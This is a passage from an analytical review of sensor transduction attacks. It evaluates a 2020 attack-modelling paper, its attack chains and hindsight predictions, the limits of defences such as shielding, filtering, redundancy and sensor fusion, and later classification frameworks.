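The table lists a detector for saturation but no specific method of preventing it. Barua and Al Faruque wrote in 2022 that no published defence could keep a sensor out of saturation, but the same article describes their own method for magnetic sensors, which generates an internal signal equal in strength and opposite in polarity to the attacker's.

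In-band attacks are the most serious difficulty. Several consist of injection alone, so a designer has no later step to block. Barua and Al Faruque found no defence that could contain a false signal with the same frequency as the real one, since a filter that removes the false signal also removes the real one.

A lidar that measures distances of up to 100 metres has to accept light of its own wavelength for about 667 nanoseconds after each pulse. Ignoring light that arrives later excludes false echoes from beyond that range, but an attacker can still make a false object appear anywhere within it. Randomly changing the direction or waveform of the pulses makes this harder, as long as the attacker cannot follow the changes in time.

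Barua and Al Faruque call encryption of the analog signal the "ultimate" solution. This is plausible for an active sensor, which can build a secret pattern into the signal it emits, but it seems unlikely to work for a microphone, because nobody can encrypt a voice before it reaches the sensor.

Finally, an attack that uses only steps missing from the 2020 paper's table can be short. Xiao and colleagues describe attacks in which a laser up to 25 metres away makes a microphone register speech by varying in brightness with a recorded voice. The light acts directly on the transducer, and their own table lists no further processing step. The 2020 table has no entry for light attacks on microphones. A designer who blocked every microphone step in that table, including radio injection, ultrasonic injection and aliasing, could still have left the sensor open to light.

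Predictive step defence is therefore better understood as a design checklist than as a guarantee. It improves on fixing one published attack at a time, because a remedy for a nonlinear amplifier works against any signal that depends on that nonlinearity, however the signal got in.

Xiao and colleagues consider it impractical to remove every imperfection during design and advise engineers to concentrate on those that attackers are most likely to exploit. In their view, the rest of the system has to help because sensor design alone cannot eliminate the weaknesses of electronic circuits. Designers can specify a valid range of inputs, but they cannot physically keep other signals out.

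### Where redundancy and fusion fail

The obvious defence is to add more sensors. Different models of motion sensor usually have different resonant frequencies, so a single tone is unlikely to affect them all. Xiao and colleagues suggest applying the same idea within one accelerometer, by giving it several transducers with different resonant frequencies.

Redundancy stops helping when the sensors share a weakness. An attacker who sends interference through a power cable can reach every sensor connected to it, and Xiao and colleagues judge redundancy ineffective against such attacks. They also rate it as costly to install and maintain. On a drone, for example, adding a motion sensor requires changing both the circuit board and the flight software.

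Sensors that are not under attack do not necessarily correct for one that is, because many fusion algorithms give more weight to the sensors they treat as more certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car combines a satellite position with a typical error of 1 metre and a lidar position with a typical error of 10 centimetres. If it weights each by the inverse square of its error, the lidar gets 100 times the weight of the satellite position, and an attack that shifts the satellite position by 10 metres moves the combined estimate by only about 10 centimetres. If poor conditions raise the lidar's typical error to 3 metres, the satellite position gets nine times the weight of the lidar, and the same attack moves the estimate by 9 metres.

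Shen and colleagues (reviewed by Xiao and colleagues) demonstrated an attack of this kind on a driving system that combined satellite positioning, lidar and motion sensors. False satellite signals controlled the combined result when the other two sources were uncertain. Nashimoto and colleagues found a similar weakness in systems that estimate tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. In both cases the attacker had to falsify only the input from the sensor that dominated the calculation.

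### More power, and what it costs the attacker

Jiang and colleagues, who include Yan, Xu and Fu from the 2020 paper, judge individual defences more harshly in their review, which covers only electromagnetic attacks. They rate a defence as low in robustness if an attacker can defeat it simply by using better equipment, such as a stronger transmitter. They give this rating to both shielding and low-pass filters. Shielding that weakens a signal by 40 decibels lets through one ten-thousandth of its power, so an attacker can achieve the original effect by transmitting 10,000 times as much power.

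Random sampling does better, with a moderate rating, because the attacker needs more skill, not just more power. Replacing electrical cables with optical fibre gets a high rating because the fibre cannot act as an antenna, but it requires an expensive redesign.

Jiang and colleagues also found that researchers had tested few of the defences they proposed. Many papers on attacks end with a short list of countermeasures that nobody has built or measured, which makes the problem seem easy to fix. The lack of testing also affects the 2020 classification, because it records which step a defence should block, not how well the defence worked in a trial.

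Shielding still has value despite its low rating. Foo Kune and colleagues used less than 10 watts in their attack on cardiac devices. If an attack needs 10 watts against an unshielded device, 40 decibels of shielding raises the requirement to 100 kilowatts at the same distance. With the original transmitter, an attacker would have to be roughly 100 times closer, within a centimetre or two instead of a metre or two.

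More power also requires larger and more expensive equipment and can endanger the attacker, according to Xiao and colleagues. An attacker can avoid some of these problems by focusing the signal on the target. But Jiang and colleagues themselves observe that the common claim that better equipment would extend the range of electromagnetic attacks remains largely unverified. So a defence that fails against an ideal attacker may still stop most real ones.

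Partial defences also multiply one another's effect when they act on different steps. This is a better argument for predictive step defence than the claim that each step can be stopped. In the toy example, suppose a shield cuts both tones tenfold, a filter in front of the component cuts them tenfold again, and a more linear component has a squared term of 0.01x² instead of 0.1x². The false tone falls from 0.025 to 0.00000025, and the attacker needs 100,000 times the original power to restore it. A signal that enters between the filter and the component avoids the first two defences, so the false tone falls only tenfold.

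## The paper's predictions and its use by later researchers

Yan and colleagues also use their steps to look for attacks that nobody has tried. They write each attack as a chain, which is an ordered list of steps. The radio attack on microphones becomes

inject (electromagnetic) → intermodulation → filtering

The same steps in a different order form a different chain. Most published attacks need fewer than five steps. Chains don't specify hardware, so comparing them can reveal similarities between attacks that exploit different components. For example, the radio and ultrasonic attacks on microphones exploit different components, but both chains contain "intermodulation → filtering".

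Predictions from chains rely on two ideas. Cross-sensor transferability is the claim that the same steps in the same order should behave similarly on any sensor, whatever the components. Chain synthesis means building a new chain from parts of known ones, most simply by replacing the injection step.

It is easier to defend the claim that the kind of effect transfers between sensors than the claim that its size does. In the toy example of intermodulation, a component with a squared term of 0.1x² produced a false tone with an amplitude of 0.025. If another sensor has the same chain but its amplifier has a squared term of 0.001x², the same input produces a tone of 0.00025. Suppose these amplitudes are in volts and each sensor has a 10-bit ADC with a range of 1 volt, so that one step is about 0.001 volts. The tone in the original sensor covers dozens of steps, while the other is smaller than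 a single step and may vanish in the rounding, so at this power only the original sensor is worth attacking.

Real sensors of the same type also differ, and five of the accelerometer models in *WALNUT* resisted the attack through the filter. A chain is therefore a reason to test whether the attack works on a particular sensor.

### Two predictions made in hindsight

To demonstrate the method, Yan and colleagues ask whether someone could have used attacks from 2013 and 2015 to derive two attacks from 2017. They then predict two new ones.

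| Use in the paper | Target and year | Chain | Authors shared with the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Microphone, 2013 | Inject (radio) → intermodulation → filtering | Fu, Kim, Xu |
| Basis | Microphone, 2013 | Inject (radio) → filtering → aliasing | Fu, Kim, Xu |
| Basis | Gyroscope, 2015 | Inject (sound) → filtering | Kim, Shin |
| Predicted in hindsight | Accelerometer, 2017 (*WALNUT*) | Inject (sound) → filtering → aliasing | Fu, Xu |
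| Predicted in hindsight | Microphone, 2017 (*DolphinAttack*) | Inject (ultrasound) → intermodulation → filtering | Xu, Yan |
| Future attack | Magnetometer | Inject (sound) → filtering → aliasing | – |
| Future attack | Accelerometer | Inject (sound) → intermodulation → filtering | – |

For *WALNUT*, the reasoning starts with the accelerometer's parts, which include an imperfect filter, an ADC and, as in the gyroscope, a mass that sound can shake. An attacker can vary the strength of the sound as the 2013 attackers varied that of their radio carrier. The 2013 work had already shown that filtering and aliasing can recover a signal from such a carrier. Combining the injection step of the gyroscope attack with the "filtering → aliasing" of the microphone attack gives the 2017 attack.

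*DolphinAttack* takes even less work to model. An engineer only has to replace radio waves with ultrasound in the first microphone chain, even though the frequencies drop from megahertz to kilohertz.

These derivations show that the notation describes the 2017 attacks well. They are much weaker evidence that the notation could have predicted the attacks, because Yan and colleagues already knew about them when they drew up the steps. Yan and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing only that the analysis "may have assisted" in predicting the attacks.

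An engineer in 2016 would also have lacked some of the facts, such as whether a microphone's transducer is nonlinear. The chain would have been correct whether the mixing happened in the transducer or the amplifier, which makes the prediction robust but rather vague. *WALNUT* also contained an attack that relied on saturation, a step found in no chain in the basis. The paper claims to derive only one of the *WALNUT* attacks.

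There is also no count of failures. The five shaping steps can follow an injection in 86 ways if a chain uses at most three of them and repeats none. Many of these make no physical sense, since aliasing happens in the ADC and no analog component comes after it. But the paper does not list the plausible chains that remained in 2016, so nobody can tell how many would have failed for each one that worked. A fair test would involve fixing the list of steps at some date, writing down every chain that a set of sensors appears to allow, and trying them all.

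Each of the four earlier studies involved at least two of the six people who wrote the 2020 paper, so the examples come from a small group with similar interests. Xu worked on the radio attack and then on both of the 2017 attacks, which suggests that reasoning by analogy from one sensor to another can be productive. But the work of researchers who already think this way is weak evidence of whether the notation would help a sensor engineer who does not.

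### Two predictions that remain open

The prediction about magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields and often serve as compasses, had some support from the start. Yan and colleagues cite a brief remark by Nashimoto and colleagues that sound affected the output of a MEMS magnetometer. Yan and colleagues add that an attacker might control the reading, not just disturb it, because the ADC makes aliasing possible and they expect some magnetometers to have inadequate filters.

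Transferability to a magnetometer is less certain than between a gyroscope and an accelerometer, because those two both measure the movement of a tiny mass, which a magnetometer need not contain. A test would have to find a frequency at which sound disturbs the magnetometer, then show that a tone at a multiple of the sampling rate produces a steady false reading.

In a 2025 review, Xiao and colleagues listed magnetometers, MEMS thermometers and clock oscillators as possible targets that researchers had not explored. Yan and Xu co-wrote both the review and the prediction, so they were well placed to know of any test. The review is good evidence that the question was still open after five years, but it does not count against the prediction.

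The other prediction is that an attacker could control an accelerometer through intermodulation. Suppose that an accelerometer's mass resonates near 5,000 Hz and an attacker plays tones at 5,000 and 5,010 Hz. A nonlinear amplifier would produce a false vibration at 10 Hz, well within the range the sensor is meant to measure. Random sampling hinders the aliasing attack, but it would not prevent this one, because the false vibration would already be in the signal when it reached the ADC.

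However, the predicted attack is close to one that already existed. A saturated amplifier, which cuts off the top of a wave, is also nonlinear, and *WALNUT* used this effect to shift the readings of motionless accelerometers. The shift should vary with the strength of the sound. A test of the new prediction would therefore need sound too weak to saturate the amplifier, since otherwise it would mostly repeat *WALNUT*'s 2017 result. For sound attacks on motion sensors, Xiao and colleagues list saturation, imperfect filters and aliasing, but not intermodulation.

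Yan and colleagues also apply transferability to defences. Researchers had proposed random sampling for accelerometers and gyroscopes, and according to the model it should also hinder the 2013 microphone attack that used aliasing. That is reasonable for aliasing, but the 2013 study also attacked microphones through intermodulation, which random sampling would not prevent.

### How later attacks fit the model

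*Light Commands* (Takeshi Sugawara, Fu and three colleagues, 2020) describes a laser attack that makes microphones register speech. Xiao and colleagues describe the attack as a series of energy conversions in which the light produces heat, the heat produces movement, and the microphone turns the movement into a voltage as it would with sound. In the SoK paper's notation, the unintended function h₁ covers everything up to the movement, and the attack is an injection with no shaping step.

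The formula fits the laser attack on microphones, but the paper's division into in-band and out-of-band signals does not. Light waves oscillate hundreds of trillions of times a second, far outside a microphone's range, while the laser's brightness varies at the frequencies of speech. If the signal counts as out-of-band, it breaks the pattern in the paper's table, where every out-of-band attack needs a shaping step. The microphone responds to the changing brightness, not to the light wave, so the conversion to audible frequencies is complete when injection ends. The attack also could not have been predicted from the known steps without first learning that light can move a microphone's diaphragm.

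*Volttack*, a 2023 attack by Kai Wang, Yan, Xu and others, fits the model less well. It manipulates sensors by making their supply voltage fluctuate. Some of the fluctuation can leak into the signal as an added voltage, which the model can represent with one more unintended function. But the supply also alters the components' own functions, for example by setting the level at which an amplifier saturates, and the 2020 paper left such attacks to future work.

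Jiang and colleagues offer a formula that deals with part of this problem. An ADC compares the signal voltage V with a reference voltage R, and an N-bit converter outputs

reading = (2ᴺ − 1) × V/R, rounded to a whole number

where V/R cannot go below 0 or above 1. Take a 10-bit converter with a reference of 3 volts and a signal of 1.2 volts. The reading is 409. If an attacker lowers the reference to 2.5 volts, the reading rises to 491, and software that still assumes 3 volts interprets it as 1.44 volts. The signal itself has not changed. Jiang and colleagues name *Volttack* as one of only a few studies that have explored attacks on the reference. They also treat the ADC's clock as a separate input that an attacker can disturb.

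The 2020 model ends at the ADC, so it does not cover attacks on the wires that carry digital readings. In 2023, Jang, Kim and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to disrupt drones through the data lines of their sensors. In such an attack, the sensor can measure correctly while the flight controller receives a wrong number. The wire acts as an antenna, just as it does in front of an amplifier. Jiang and colleagues treat a digital input as a one-bit ADC, and with N = 1 their formula gives 1 when the voltage is above half the reference and 0 when it is below. The 2020 paper's exclusion of these attacks is therefore a choice of scope, and an engineer who follows the paper could protect the sensor but overlook the cable.

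### What later frameworks changed

Barua and Al Faruque responded to the state of the field in 2022 with a checklist for defences, which they call the "Golden reference". It requires a defence to:

- work against both in-band and out-of-band signals
- keep the sensor out of saturation
- contain a false signal that has the same frequency as the real one
- cover active and passive sensors, if necessary with a separate defence for each
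- operate in real time
- leave the sensor's speed and bandwidth intact

The requirements overlap, because a defence that works against every in-band signal also works against a false signal at the real one's frequency. But the last two go beyond the 2020 formulas for prevention, which require only that the error become much smaller. A defence could satisfy those formulas and still make a drone's gyroscope too slow for flight.

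Xiao and colleagues made a larger change by redefining "out-of-band". They divide the responses that a sensor's designers did not intend into two groups. An out-of-range response involves the right kind of signal at an amplitude or frequency beyond the sensor's limits. A cross-field response involves a different kind of signal.

| Attack | Band in the 2020 paper | Type in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
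| Laser dazzles a camera | In-band | Out-of-range (amplitude) |
| Ultrasound commands a microphone | Out-of-band | Out-of-range (frequency) |
| Sound controls an accelerometer | Out-of-band | Cross-field |
| Laser commands a microphone | Not listed | Cross-field |

The newer scheme handles *Light Commands* easily and prompts designers to consider what else their materials might respond to. But it also has unclear boundaries. It classes sound as cross-field for an accelerometer because it separates acoustic from mechanical signals, even though sound shakes the sensor's mass much as real acceleration does. A frequency limit at least gives designers a number they can look up.

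Xiao and colleagues also criticise the 2020 paper for focusing on attack techniques without identifying what sensor vulnerabilities have in common. This seems unfair, because the paper's shaping steps are largely a list of these common vulnerabilities, and saturation, nonlinearity, imperfect filters and aliasing all reappear in the newer framework. They also note that the 2020 paper omits side channels, through which a sensor leaks information, for example when a touchscreen's radio emissions reveal what someone types. That is true, but the paper was meant to cover only false readings.

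Their complaint that it overlooks practicality is stronger. They score attacks by the knowledge required, the range, and the cost and size of the equipment. The equipment for a laser attack on a microphone costs roughly $1,000 to $5,000, although at long range the laser needs a tripod. Radio attacks generally have a short range, and several needed equipment worth more than $10,000. A designer with a limited budget would want this information, and the chains don't include it.

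The same is true of their point that a false reading does not always harm the whole system. Feedback control can absorb some disturbances, and drone flight controllers withstand most false vibrations above about 5 Hz. But feedback can also turn an error into a wrong correction, and errors in a measured rotation rate add up over time. If a gyroscope reads one degree per second too high and nothing corrects it, the estimated heading is wrong by 60 degrees after a minute. When the rate error is constant, the heading error grows in proportion to time, although Xiao and colleagues call such growth exponential. Sensor fusion can likewise reject a false reading, or pass it on if the attacked sensor dominates.

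The 2020 paper's error e, the distance between the actual reading and the one the attacker wants, no longer measures success when the attacker has to fool an AI system that interprets the readings. A replayed voice command may reach the microphone intact and still fail a check of who is speaking, so even a nearly perfect imitation might not work. Attackers can also search for signals that exploit a neural network's mistakes, such as small clusters of false lidar points that it takes for an object, and many different readings might fool it.

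Jiang and colleagues cover only electromagnetic attacks, and their account of how a signal gets in closely resembles the 2020 model: the attacker's converted signal is added to the true voltage, and their function T corresponds to h. They also distinguish two kinds of timing control, which supplies some of the timing vocabulary that the 2020 paper left undefined. An attacker who injects speech into a microphone can start at any moment and needs only relative control, while one who wants to press a particular key on a touchscreen has to match the screen's internal timing and needs absolute control. They make a similar distinction for amplitude.

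Jiang and colleagues, however, report little progress on prediction. They call the ability to predict a device's susceptibility by simulation the ultimate scientific goal of research on electromagnetic attacks, and write that quantitative prediction will need much more work. They also ask how findings from easily accessible systems could extend to untested ones. Three of the 2020 paper's authors helped to pose this open question in 2026, although their earlier paper had presented something very similar, cross-sensor transferability, as a property of its model.

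### Citation and use

The clearest reuse of the model is by Bolton, who helped devise it. In his doctoral thesis, *Protecting the Security of Sensor Systems* (2022), he renames it the Transduction Attack Model but keeps its notation, steps and scheme for classifying defences. The thesis's contents list still has a section on predictive defence but none on predicting attacks.

The thesis also shows a difficulty with the model's scope. In one case study, a 5 kHz tone at 117.2 decibels stopped a hard disk from writing data. Audible sound like this pushes the disk's head off its track, while ultrasound can cause false readings in the shock sensor that protects the drive. Bolton calls both transduction attacks, but his model covers only the one on the shock sensor. He reasons that when the head really moves, the sensor's measurements still reflect reality.

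Outside that group, Barua and Al Faruque cite the 2020 paper once, for the term "transduction attack". They use their own notation, which adds a false signal only at the transducer. They also write that the literature contains no systematic approach to defence, although the 2020 paper had classified defences by the steps they block two years earlier.

Xiao and colleagues discuss the paper at more length but replace its functions with their own. Jiang and colleagues do not cite it among their 118 references, although three of them co-wrote it and they describe injection in much the same way. They give the lack of a unified, model-based understanding of electromagnetic attacks as a reason for their work.

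None of these three reviews mentions an independent research group or a manufacturer that has described a sensor in the 2020 notation. The notation's use in industry remains unknown, since companies seldom publish the engineering documents that would contain such a model.
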